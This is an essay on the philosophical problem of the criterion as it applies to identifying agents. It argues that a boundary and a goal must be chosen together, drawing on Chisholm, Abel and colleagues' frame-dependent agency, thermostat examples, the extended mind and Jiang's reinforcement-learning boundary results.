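# The problem of the criterion for agents: why a boundary and a goal must be chosen before an agent can be identified

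## The problem of the criterion and its form for agents

The problem of the criterion is a puzzle about how an inquiry can get started. Picking out the genuine cases of something seems to require a test, but trusting the test seems to require already having some genuine cases to check it against. Philosophers have mostly discussed the puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge, where the cases are true beliefs or items of knowledge. But it can arise wherever people sort things into kinds, including agents, which are roughly systems that act on their environment in pursuit of a goal. Nearly everyone agrees that a person is an agent and a rock is not, but people disagree about thermostats, bacteria, companies and computer programs, and it is not obvious what would settle the disagreement.

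### The ancient circle

The earliest surviving statement of the puzzle is in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of Greek scepticism from the late second century CE. These sceptics, called Pyrrhonists, set an equal argument against every argument and so came to suspend judgement. Their opponents, the Stoics and the Epicureans, held that people have a "criterion of truth", a means of finding out what is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the Epicureans used sense-impressions, preconceptions and feelings as their criterion, and accepted these without proof. The Stoics used a special class of impressions, so clear that they guaranteed their own truth.

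The sceptic's argument starts from disagreement. A tower looks round from a distance and square from close up, and one observer finds a thing warm while another finds it cool. Neither observer can judge the dispute, since each is a party to it, so anyone who prefers one appearance to the other needs a criterion for doing so. Accepting that criterion requires a proof that it is sound, but accepting the proof requires a criterion for telling good proofs from bad ones. Sextus Empiricus concludes that neither proof nor criterion is credible, because each depends on the other for its credibility.

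He also rejects the two obvious responses, which Sankey (2011) presents together in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*. The first is to assume the criterion without justification, but then an opponent may equally assume the opposite. The *Outlines* adds that if assuming things were good enough, one might as well assume the conclusion and skip the proof. The second is to justify the criterion by a further criterion, which needs another to justify it, and so on without end.

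The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Sextus suspends judgement about whether criteria of truth exist, since denying them would be one more dogma. He separates a criterion for believing that something is real from a criterion for acting. For action he is content with appearances, so he eats when he is hungry and follows custom. We can make the same distinction about agents, and treat a neighbour's dog as an agent for every practical purpose without knowing how to prove that it is one.

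### Two questions and three answers

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the puzzle its modern form in a 1973 lecture, reprinted in *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982). He uses Descartes's example of sorting a pile of apples. Someone who wants to throw out the bad apples has little difficulty, because she already knows how good ones look, feel and taste. She has no such method for sorting her beliefs, and is still looking for one. Chisholm asks what we know and how we are to decide whether we know it. We could use a list of things we know to work out the marks of knowledge, or use those marks to draw up the list, but without either it is hard to see where to begin.

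Methodism starts from a test and uses it to decide the cases. Chisholm's examples are Locke and Hume, for whom a belief is good only if it stands in the right relation to sense experience. Chisholm objects that methodists adopt a sweeping generalisation before looking at a single case, and so have no reason to prefer it to some other test. He also objects that this particular test rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. By that test, Hume can know that certain sensations are occurring, but not that there are trees or other people.

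Particularism starts from clear cases and derives the test from them. The English philosopher G. E. Moore, its model, held up his hand and insisted that he knew it was a hand, and that any theory implying otherwise should be rejected. Chisholm sides with Moore. He thinks we can derive general principles from such cases, for instance that the senses deserve trust on any occasion unless something about that occasion gives grounds for suspicion. He denies that Moore has to apply a test before he can know about the hand. *The limits of cognition*, a chapter on relativism and scepticism, also finds that the ancient argument goes wrong by requiring a test first. A man who sees a flag on the building opposite has good, though fallible, reason to believe that there is a flag, even if he has no prior criterion for sorting true appearances from false ones.

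Scepticism holds that neither question has an answer until the other has one, so neither has an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* argues that problems with particularism and methodism do not establish scepticism by default, because scepticism makes two assumptions of its own: that neither question has an independent answer, and that questions without independent answers have no answers. Particularists and methodists reject the first assumption, and the sceptic can offer them no support for it.

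So every answer assumes something that its rivals dispute. Chisholm says that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." He defends particularism on the grounds that we do know many things, which is what particularism assumes from the start. When the philosopher Robert Amico pressed him on this, Chisholm replied that the problem has no solution, and that particularism is preferable because it allows a reasonable account of knowledge while the alternatives allow no progress. He also allowed that there might be a better version of methodism than Hume's. This modest defence shifts the question slightly, from whether the starting point is correct to whether it allows progress.

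Later writers tried to do without either kind of starting point. Andrew Cling, Michael DePaul and Ted Poston have each defended some form of the coherence answer, which begins with beliefs about particular cases and beliefs about the right test, all open to revision. When a test rules out a case that seems clear, we give up whichever is less secure, and we continue until the cases and the tests support each other. Cling agrees with the sceptic that neither question can be answered independently of the other, but denies that this makes them unanswerable.

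The coherence answer is attractive because it describes what careful people often do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several problems with it. Cling's version assumes that neither question has an independent answer, which begs the question against the particularist and the methodist. DePaul's version takes no stand on independence, but it begins with beliefs about cases and tests, and the sceptic disputes that anyone is entitled to those beliefs. Cling eventually moved to a sceptical position, and DePaul came to agree with Chisholm that every answer begs the question. Earl Conee proposed a more cautious variant that begins only with how things seem, and it may avoid begging the question. However, its method of mutual adjustment can end up justifying itself, and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of circularity is harmless.

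Philosophers also disagree about how many answers the problem has. Cling once counted eight non-sceptical ones. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, allows only two, one sceptical and one not, and reports that Thomas Kelly sees a spectrum between particularism and methodism.

### Why this is not just the regress of reasons

The problem of the criterion is closely related to the regress of reasons, which resembles the child's game of asking "why?" forever. In *Infinitism*, Klein describes the regress as follows. I give a reason for a belief, you ask for my reason for that reason, and the questioning either never ends, returns to a reason I have already used, or stops at something for which I give no reason. *The epistemic regress problem* presents the regress as three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true: reasons need support, endless regresses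 alone support nothing, and some proposition does have support.

The regress problem threatens any belief, and it doesn't involve tests or kinds. Sextus Empiricus presents it separately, as a set of general patterns of argument (regress, bare assumption, circular proof) with no criterion in them. The problem of the criterion concerns sorting. It requires a class of cases and a general standard for membership, and the question is which comes first. Cling thinks both problems are instances of one deeper paradox about reasons, and he may be right, but a reply to one need not be a reply to the other. If some beliefs stand firm with no further reason behind them, the regress stops, but we still have to say which beliefs those are and how we can tell.

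Two engineers may agree on every physical fact about a thermostat, have no doubts about how they know those facts, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. They disagree because they lack an accepted test for agency, or an accepted verdict on things like thermostats from which to build one, rather than because of a regress of reasons about the wiring.

### A driver on the way to work

An ordinary example will introduce the terms needed to state the puzzle properly for agents. A woman is driving to work on a wet morning and wants to arrive by nine.

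The *system* is the part of the world under study, and the *environment* is everything else that interacts with it. A *boundary* divides the variables that belong to the system from those that belong to the environment. A variable is any quantity that can take different values, such as the car's speed or the angle of the steering wheel. If we put the boundary at the driver's skin, the car belongs to the environment, along with the road and the rain. Inputs such as the sight of brake lights ahead and the tug of the wheel then cross the boundary into the driver, and her actions cross it outward as pressure from her hands and feet.

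Her *goal* is the outcome she pursues. We can write it as a set of good states (at her desk by nine, nobody hurt) or as a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes we take her to prefer. Arriving on time might get 10, arriving late 6 and a crash minus 1,000. Unlike a set of good states, a utility function can represent trade-offs, such as how much lateness she would accept to avoid a small risk of crashing.

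Her *policy* is the rule that determines which action she takes, or the probability of each action, given her inputs. For example, she might brake at every red light, and at an amber one nine times in ten. It is easy to confuse her policy with her goal, which is what she is trying to achieve, because we usually guess the goal from what she does.

An *agent* is a system that, like this driver, acts on its environment in pursuit of a goal. The dispute is over what exactly that requires.

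We chose to draw the boundary at the driver's skin, but we could have drawn it elsewhere. If the system includes the car, the actions are the forces of the tyres on the road. If it includes only her brain, her muscles are part of the environment and the actions are nerve signals. Drivers also group a vehicle with its driver when they complain that a van cut in front of them. Moving the boundary changes what counts as an input or an action, but not what happens on the road.

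### Which things are agents, and how can we tell?

Chisholm's two questions have counterparts for agents. Which things are agents, and by what test do we tell? In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take two examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat regulating a room. They ask in what sense either has agency and what principles we could use to decide.

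Attempts to define an agent easily become circular. Suppose someone proposes that an agent is anything that brings some quantity back to a set value after a disturbance. People pass this test because they keep their body temperature steady. A thermostat passes too, and so does a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back to the lowest point whenever a finger pushes it aside. If we call the marble a counterexample, we are relying on a prior view about which things are agents. If we instead accept that the marble is a very simple agent, we are relying on the test and need a reason to trust it. That reason will probably be that the test gets the other cases right, which we can only judge by using a prior view about which things are agents.

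The standard responses to the problem of the criterion also apply to agents. A particularist would start from judgments about cases, such as that people are agents and rocks are not, and fit a test to them. A methodist would start with a definition and accept whatever it implies about marbles. A coherence theorist would revise the test and the judgments about cases in light of each other, and a sceptic would decline to sort things into agents and non-agents.

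Chisholm's apples are already separate from one another, and beliefs more or less are too, so the sorter only has to decide which are good. With agents, before we can test part of the world for agency, we have to pick out that part by drawing a boundary. The test therefore needs a boundary as well as a goal. Abel and colleagues choose the boundary first and judge the goal relative to it. This is reasonable, because a goal shows up in what a system does, and we can't say what a system does until it has a boundary. But the natural reason to draw the boundary around the driver, rather than around her left hand and the car radio, is that the driver is the one trying to get somewhere, and that reason uses the goal to choose the boundary. The same problem arises if she switches on the cruise control. An observer who takes the goal to be a steady 100 kilometres an hour will draw the boundary around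 the cruise control. One who takes it to be reaching the office by nine will draw it around the driver, perhaps including the cruise control as part of her equipment. Boundary and goal fit each other well in both cases, so we can't use the fit to decide which pair to start from.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any verdict on agency is relative to prior choices of this sort. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a feature of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That is a real drawback for anyone who hoped to discover agents as objective features of the world, but it does not show that the relative view is false. To show that, someone would have to find either the boundary or the goal without relying on the other or on some further choice.

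## The argument that agency is relative to prior choices

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They list four conditions, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and a system must meet all four to have agency. It must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions. It must have a goal or norm that governs its dealings with its environment, which they call normativity. And it must be adaptive, meaning that it selects its outputs based on its inputs to pursue the goal.

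They mainly argue that nobody can check any of the four conditions without first making a commitment that the system does not determine. They call these four commitments, one for each condition, a reference frame.

### What each condition needs

Individuality requires a boundary between an agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Someone tapping her way across a dark room treats the stick almost as part of her hand, while someone choosing a stick in a shop treats it as an object. Either boundary is reasonable, and Nan Jiang has shown that even an agent's best policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

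To decide whether a system is the source of its own actions, we first need to choose a set of variables. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems different, because the movement starts inside the bird. Causal models can make this contrast precise, but as Kenton and colleagues point out, whether such a model contains an agent depends on which variables someone chose to include.

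Normativity requires a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones, because behaviour alone does not rule out the trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always outputs "set the room to 20 degrees" can appear to have that goal. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Possible principles include a preference for simple goals and Dennett's question of whether it is useful to describe the system as having a goal at all.

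To call a system adaptive, we must decide which changes in its behaviour count. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that we should ask what it is adaptive to. In *Memory Systems Study*, a report for 1962–63, the engineers Peterson, DeVries and Melsa wrote that Zadeh counted a system as adaptive if it met specified requirements for specified inputs. They objected that this made the word useless, because "adaptive" would mean the same as "successful" and every control system would qualify. But they could not define adaptivity purely from a system's outward behaviour either. Their own definition relied on the designer's purpose and on which parts the designer could change. They also noted that deciding what belongs to the system is always subjective.

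*Adaptive Control Theory*, a late-1960s article in the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, illustrates the choice with a relay controller, which is either fully on or fully off, like the switch in a simple heating thermostat. Suppose the relay runs a 2-kilowatt heater. It supplies 2 kilowatts per degree of error when the room is one degree too cold, but only half a kilowatt per degree when the room is four degrees too cold. An engineer who thinks of control policies as fixed ratios of heat to error will therefore see the relay switching policies as the error changes, and may call it adaptive. If she adds "fully on or fully off" to her list of policies, the same relay always follows one policy and is not adaptive. The article concludes that adaptivity is a relation between a controller, the thing it controls and a purpose, and that someone has to assign the purpose.

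### How far the argument reaches

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument. They acknowledge that they give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

Their four supporting claims also differ in strength. They say that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, but about the source of action they say only that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. I think this supports the conclusion that judging agency requires a frame, but it doesn't show that the verdict on every system changes from frame to frame. A healthy adult might count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously propose.

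The choice of boundary also may not make agency relative at all. If one engineer draws the boundary around a thermostat's control box and another draws it around the whole heated room, they may just be talking about different things. Height isn't relative just because Anna is tall and her brother is short. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone, since the other three conditions also depend on frames.

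But a similar doubt applies to adaptivity. Once two engineers settle whether following a single fixed rule counts as adapting, they may have nothing left to disagree about. Similarly, if one person measures a distance in statute miles (5,280 feet) and another in nautical miles (about 6,076 feet), they are using one word for two units rather than taking different perspectives on the distance.

Still, which thing we are discussing can't always settle the boundary, because sometimes we have not yet picked one out. The argument for a circle begins with questions like whether there is an agent anywhere in the house, and where, which we can't answer by first specifying the agent we mean.

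### The circular argument

Abel and colleagues claim that agency is relative to a frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They do not claim that the choices depend on one another in a circle, and in fact they describe the commitments as independent. The circular argument, which we met with the driver and her cruise control, is a further step. Set out premise by premise, it goes like this:

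1. Pursuing a goal means producing some outputs rather than others in response to inputs, so only something with inputs and outputs can have a goal.
2. A thing's inputs and outputs are whatever crosses its boundary, so we need a boundary before we can ascribe a goal to it.
3. Many different boundaries are possible in any part of the world.
4. So we need some ground for choosing one of them.
5. The usual ground is what the system is for, which is its goal.
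6. So we need the boundary to find the goal, and the goal to find the boundary.

Attempts to define an agent from scratch support the opening steps. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) starts with a simple mathematical universe and looks for agents inside it. He defines entities first, then their actions and perceptions, and leaves goals for later work because, he argues, we must be able to assign a sequence of actions and perceptions to one entity over time before any goal-directed behaviour can appear.

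Step 2 seems to survive the objection that goals sometimes come first. A visitor may notice that a house stays at 20 degrees through a hard frost, and only then look for whatever keeps it warm. But she has noticed only a steady temperature, which a cave can also have without anything in it trying to keep it steady. To say that something in the house is pursuing 20 degrees, she has to find a thing whose outputs respond to the cold.

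In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2015) argues that no system has a single legitimate boundary, and that where to draw one depends on the questions people want to ask. One of her everyday examples is a town that dumps its sewage in a river. The town may treat the end of the pipe as the edge of the problem, but the towns downstream will soon show that the boundary has to include the whole river. It may also have to include the soil and groundwater, though probably not the next watershed.

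Meadows is talking about the purpose of the people asking, so this doesn't support step 5, because the circle needs the purpose of the system. The two are easy to confuse because she also includes purpose in her definition of a system. The Post Carbon Institute's *Systems Thinking and the Future of Cities* quotes that definition, which requires elements, interconnections and "a function or purpose". By that definition, we can't tell whether we have found a whole system or just a piece of one without some idea of what it is for. Identifying a system is therefore circular if the system's own purpose decides the boundary, but not if the inquirer's purpose does, in which case the boundary depends on who is asking.

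The closest parallel to the circle in this literature comes from planning. Ulrich (2018), in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, describes an "eternal triangle" of boundaries, facts and values. The facts and values that planners should consider depend on where they draw the boundary, and where they should draw it depends on those facts and values. He recommends examining each corner in light of the other two rather than giving up.

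I think step 5 is the weakest, since there may be other grounds for choosing a boundary than the usual one. Biehl, for example, looks for entities among patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, and this test does not involve goals. If such a test picked out the right boundaries, we could find them without first choosing a goal, and the circularity would not arise.

Even if all the steps hold, mutual dependence does not by itself prevent an answer. Take the equations x = 2y and y = x − 3. Each gives one unknown in terms of the other, but only x = 6 and y = 3 satisfy both. The unknowns in x = y + 1 and y = x − 1 also depend on each other, but infinitely many pairs satisfy those equations. So if boundary and goal depend on each other, a choice is needed only if more than one pairing fits.

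### One thermostat, two boundaries, two goals

Suppose a thermostat's control box hangs in an unheated hallway, where it is 8 degrees. The box is wired to a temperature sensor in the living room. It turns on an electric heater when the living room falls below 19 degrees and turns it off when the room rises above 21.

We can draw the boundary around the control box alone, so that the input is the sensor reading and the output is the signal to the heater. Or we can draw it around the box, the heater and the living room, so that the input is the cold coming through the walls and the output is the current the system draws from the mains.

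We can isolate the effect of boundary and goal by holding the other commitments fixed. The variables are the temperatures, the signal and the current. A system pursues a goal if its outputs change in a way that restores the good state after an outside disturbance. Any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation.

| Boundary | Goal: keep something outside the system near 20 °C | Goal: keep the system's own interior near 20 °C |
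|---|---|---|
| Control box alone | Agent: when the living room cools, the box turns on the heater and the room warms up | Not an agent: the box stays as cold as the hallway |
| Box, heater and living room | Not an agent: the street gets no warmer | Agent: in a frost it draws more current, and its interior, which is nearly all living room, stays warm |

Two pairings of boundary and goal fit the wiring and the temperatures equally well. In one, a small controller keeps a room warm. In the other, a large system keeps itself warm, as a dog does by shivering.

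Both successful pairings involve the same good state, a living room near 20 degrees. If we state the goal that way, both boundaries produce an agent, provided that a goal can lie inside the system that pursues it. A stricter test might require an agent to control something in its environment, and the larger system would then fail, along with the shivering dog. If the adaptation test also excludes following a fixed rule, no cell in the table contains an agent.

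We also can't remove the relativity by saying that something is an agent if it passes in at least one frame. The broken thermostat would then probably qualify, since by Zadeh's standard it is adaptive to whatever weather suits its fixed output. If we require a system to pass in every frame, it is hard to think of anything that would. We could require it to pass in every sensible frame, but then we would need a way to tell which frames are sensible.

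### Relative, underdetermined, circular, arbitrary

Four claims about agency are easy to confuse. Agency is relative if whether something counts as an agent depends on a choice of frame. It is underdetermined if more than one frame is compatible with all the facts about the world. Its definition is circular if we need the goal to specify the boundary and the boundary to specify the goal. And the choice of frame is arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer one frame to another.

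Relativity does not imply underdetermination, because the facts could pick out one correct frame for each system. Whether a train is late, for example, depends on a timetable, but there is normally a fact about which timetable the railway is using. Relativity does not imply circularity either, since someone can stipulate a boundary and then look for goals, without using the goals to choose the boundary.

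Circularity doesn't imply underdetermination, as the equations with a single solution show. Underdetermination requires that several pairings of boundary and goal fit, as they do for the thermostat, at least under the tests we fixed. If the facts allow two frames that give different verdicts, the verdict depends on a choice, so underdetermination of this kind does imply relativity.

If the choice of frame is arbitrary, it is also underdetermined, because if the facts settled which frame was correct, we would have a reason to use it. But we can also have a reason to choose a frame when the facts don't settle which is correct. For example, the laws of hydrology don't determine where a town's sewage problem ends, but residents who care about their neighbours' drinking water have an excellent reason to include the river.

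Abel and colleagues move quickly from saying that agency is relative to a frame to calling the frame's commitments arbitrary. They then ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, which would be a strange question if no frame were better than any other. They probably mean that the system does not fix the frame, and their argument supports this weaker claim much better than the claim that all frames are equally good. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) is more careful on this point. It also defines an agent relative to explicit choices, such as what counts as outside and how far ahead to look, but it denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect" and compares systems only under matching choices.

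### Is agency like velocity?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frames make agency a matter of perspective, and proposes an alternative that sorts systems by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory and turn inputs directly into outputs. Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule. Class III systems, the only ones that can be agents, change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

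However, this classification also seems to need a frame. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, though bang-bang control is another name for on-off control. The two entries may differ in how much detail the description includes. At 20 degrees, our thermostat's heater could be on or off, depending on whether the room last crossed 19 or 21, so a full description has to include some memory, while a simpler one with a single threshold leaves it out. Neither description puts the thermostat in Class III, so it is still not an agent. But if we draw the boundary around the thermostat and an owner who changes its settings as she learns how draughty the house is, the combined system seems to belong in Class III.

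A more general reply to the objection is that agency can be relative to a frame and still be objective once someone has specified the frame, as velocity is. A body's velocity depends on a free choice of reference system and is not intrinsic to the body (Oziewicz and Page 2011). A passenger asleep on a train has zero velocity relative to her seat and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and anyone who measures her speed correctly from the platform will get 100. Similarly, according to the encyclopaedia article on adaptive control, engineers can use well-defined procedures to determine how adaptive a controller is once they agree on a point of view.

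This is a good reply, but it may make agency look simpler than it is, because velocity also has rules for converting between frames. If the passenger wakes up and walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour, her velocity relative to the platform is 105. At very high speeds simple addition fails, and physicists use w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where u is her velocity relative to the train, v is the train's velocity relative to the platform, w is her velocity relative to the platform and c is the speed of light. In both cases, we can work out her velocity in one frame from her velocity in the other and the relative motion of the two frames.

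I don't think there is a general rule for converting a verdict about agency in one frame into a verdict in another. Suppose we know that the control box is an agent whose goal is to keep something outside it near 20 degrees, and we then widen the boundary to include the heater and the living room. To find out whether this larger system is an agent, we have to go back to the heat flows and the wiring and run all the tests again. With a full description of the house, we can do this for any frame, but we still can't derive the new verdict from the old one. Abel and colleagues also have not defined frames formally, so a conversion rule would have nothing to apply to yet.

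Physicists have something closer to a conversion rule in one special case. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) describes how to move from one observer's perspective to another's in quantum experiments where the order of events is not fixed. Moving to Alice's perspective can deprive Bob of his agency, because he appears there as two coordinated components, neither of which is an independent agent. He is no longer a single observer with inputs and outputs in one place. The rule is precise, but it deals with something more like a boundary than a goal, so we could not use it to convert verdicts about thermostats.

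We might instead look for whatever stays the same in every frame. Halvorson (2023), in *Invariance and ontology in relativistic physics*, quotes an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which an observer on Earth sees an oblong block and an observer on another star sees a cube. Eddington concluded that the real object is four-dimensional and that each observer measures a different three-dimensional section of it. For the thermostat, the equivalent would be the whole physical process in the house, which accounts for every cell in the table. But we could describe that process without identifying which part of it is the agent. Debs and Redhead, in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, add that a thing is invariant only under a specified set of transformations. To find what is invariant about agency, we would also have to choose which changes of boundary and goal to allow.

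Physics also has a case that resembles the circle itself, which Norton, a philosopher of physics, describes in his online textbook *Einstein for Everyone*. To synchronise two distant clocks with a flash of light, we need to know how long the light takes to travel between them, but to measure that we need clocks that are already synchronised. Einstein called this "a logical circle", and he avoided it by defining the light's travel time as the same in both directions. If a flash leaves clock A at 0 and returns at 4, clock B should then read 2 when the flash reaches it. We could instead set clock B to read 1 at that moment, in which case light takes one unit of time to go and three to return. A simple procedure converts one description into the other, and every measurement comes out the same.

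Norton separates this from the relativity of simultaneity, which is settled physics and concerns what happens when we move between frames. Whether we are also free to choose a definition within a single frame is still controversial. In 1977 David Malament proved that, once we pick a frame, the facts about what can causally affect what allow only one non-trivial definition of simultaneity, Einstein's. Peter Spirtes then showed that other definitions are possible if we may also use the difference between past and future. So a choice that looks free may have only one option, depending on which facts we are allowed to use, and the same could be true of an agent's boundary.

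## How moving the boundary changes the agent

We can test how much depends on an agent's boundary by moving the boundary while leaving the world as it is. In Bohr's original account, from 1929, a stick feels like an object when we hold it loosely, but when we grip it firmly, we seem to feel things at its far end. This comes close to such a test, but the grip changes as well as the boundary.

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an example of moving the boundary between observer and observed, which *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) quotes. Suppose someone takes a temperature. We can put the thermometer on the observer's side and say he measures the temperature. We can count the mercury as part of what he observes, calculate how far it expands, and say he sees a column of a certain length. Or we can follow the light into his eye and say his retina registers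 an image. Von Neumann concluded that the boundary is "arbitrary to a very large extent", and in his treatment the predicted readings are the same wherever we put it.

Bohr, who gave us the example of the stick, did not think physicists were free to choose where the boundary goes. According to *Bohr, QBism, and Beyond* (2019), Heisenberg and Pauli were willing to treat instruments as an extension of the observer, but Bohr insisted on a line between the observer and the apparatus, because without the apparatus there is no object to investigate.

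### Otto's notebook

An observer need not have a goal, so we learn little about agents from these examples. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) move the boundary of someone who has a goal. They start with a player of the computer game Tetris, who must fit falling shapes into slots. She can turn a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit at all. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant turned the shapes, we would call that thinking, so we should say the same of using the button. We can't object that the button is outside the skin, because the question is whether the mind stops at the skin.

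"The Extended Mind" sets out what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of someone's thinking if it does something we would readily count as thinking had it happened in their head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but walks to 51st Street because 51st Street is the address in his notebook.

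Moving the boundary changes how we describe the two men, but not where they walk. If the boundary is at the skin, they have the same beliefs and the same policy of going to whatever address the notebook gives, but they receive different inputs. If the boundary includes the notebooks, they have different beliefs about where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers prefer the second description because it is simpler, since the first adds a belief about the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does.

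The main objection is that a thing can affect a process without being part of it. A cold draught makes a thermostat switch on, for example, but it isn't a component of the thermostat. Adams and Aizawa make this objection with a joke in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. *An Algorithmic Metaphysics of Self-Patterns* spells out the reasoning they reject, which is that if a thinking process depends on an outside thing and interacts with it, that thing is part of the process.

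This is right about coupling, since wherever we draw a boundary, things outside it will affect things inside it as inputs. The pencil example is less of a problem, because a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and the claim about Otto concerns the whole system that includes the notebook. Clark and Chalmers also require more than coupling, since the notebook has to be reliably there when Otto needs it. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) lists further conditions from the later debate, for instance that the user can get at the information easily and believes it more or less automatically.

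But these conditions refer to a user. Otto carries the notebook and trusts it, so we must identify Otto without the notebook before we can ask whether it is part of him. The parity principle, in its original wording, also applies "as we confront some task", and a task has a goal. So the argument for moving the boundary outward relies on an earlier boundary and an earlier goal.

Critics such as Adams and Aizawa also need a test. They think the nature of the processes inside a thing should matter, so they have to say which kinds of process count as thinking. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher (a different Adams) take a middle position. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind confuses coupling with being a part, but they agree that we need to know when thinking spreads across a coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means,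 which seems close to asking whether the whole is already an agent.

White and colleagues now treat the mind's boundaries as multiple and always shifting. They imagine Utto, a stressed man whose home learns his habits, holds back emails while he is concentrating and makes frivolous online spending more difficult. If he spends nothing one evening, we can describe that same evening as self-control by drawing the boundary around Utto and his home, or as restraint by something outside him by drawing it around Utto alone.

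### One learner, two guarantees

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs use rewards to learn which actions to take, have to choose a boundary between the agent and its environment before they can define a problem. They often place it well inside the body. The forum post *The definition of self* quotes the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, who count an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of its environment.

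In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) shows that moving the boundary can change an agent's optimal value function, which gives the most reward that anyone could expect to collect from each situation and action onward. For example, programs that learn to play video games usually shrink the screen image before processing it. We can say that the environment supplies a small image, or that the agent receives a large image and shrinks it. The program runs the same way under both descriptions, but its optimal value function can differ.

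His smallest example has two situations, one action and one step. We can picture it as a lamp that shows red or green equally often, behind a filter that makes both look grey. The action earns 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green. The learner's only candidate estimate of the reward is 0.5, whatever the colour.

A standard result guarantees the learner an average reward of at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + a))

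Here v* is the best average reward available, and a is the average squared gap between the true values and the closest estimate the learner can form. The term ε measures how far the learner falls short of that closest estimate, and C grows if the data rarely includes some actions. With one action and one candidate estimate, C is 1 and ε is 0, which leaves a, and a depends on the boundary.

| | Filter inside the agent | Filter in the environment |
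|---|---|---|
| What reaches the agent | Red or green | Grey |
| True values | 1 for red, 0 for green | 0.5 |
| Learner's estimate | 0.5 for both | 0.5 |
| Average squared gap (a) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No reward in this problem is below 0, so a guarantee of −0.5 adds no information. In practice the learner loses no reward, since it has only one possible action. The guarantee is lower in the first column because the theory compares the learner with the true values for red and green, and the learner can't tell red from green.

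The learning algorithm doesn't depend on the boundary. It picks the estimate with the smallest squared error on its data, and on every trial the estimate is 0.5 and the reward is 0 or 1, wherever we put the filter. Jiang shows that an analysis can also be independent of the boundary if it refers to situations and actions only through the learner's own estimates, averaged over data that the learner could naturally collect. He replaces the assumption that the learner can represent the true values with two requirements: one of its candidate estimates must be right on average, and the learner must be able to find that estimate by minimising squared error. The estimate of 0.5 meets both requirements under either boundary, and the new guarantee is 0.5 under both.

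The second requirement matters. Suppose red and green both pay 0.5, and the learner can estimate either 1 for red and 0 for green, or 0.6 for both. The first option is right on average but has a squared error of 0.25. The learner picks the second, even though it is wrong on average, because its squared error is only 0.01.

Jiang extends the analysis to fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm for problems with many steps. He doesn't ask researchers to give up the older kind of analysis, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier. His own result also holds the learner's set of candidate estimates fixed. That set already reflects what the learner can tell apart, so it partly takes the place of a boundary. The result would not help anyone who had not yet identified the learner.

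The boundary can also change which policy is best. Consider a game with the same structure as another of Jiang's examples. A player wearing a blindfold ends up in front of two glass doors, with a prize worth 1 behind one of them. The prize is behind the left door 90 per cent of the time if she takes the long route, and 60 per cent of the time if she takes the short route.

If we count the blindfold as part of the player, the sight of the prize reaches her boundary. The best policy is then to open whichever door has the prize behind it, which always earns 1 by either route. If we count the blindfold as part of the environment, the best policy is to take the long route and open the left door, which earns 0.9 on average. A player who does this plays optimally for the second boundary but not for the first. Someone learning the game by copying a player without a blindfold might learn nothing useful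 about the route, because that player has no reason to prefer either route.

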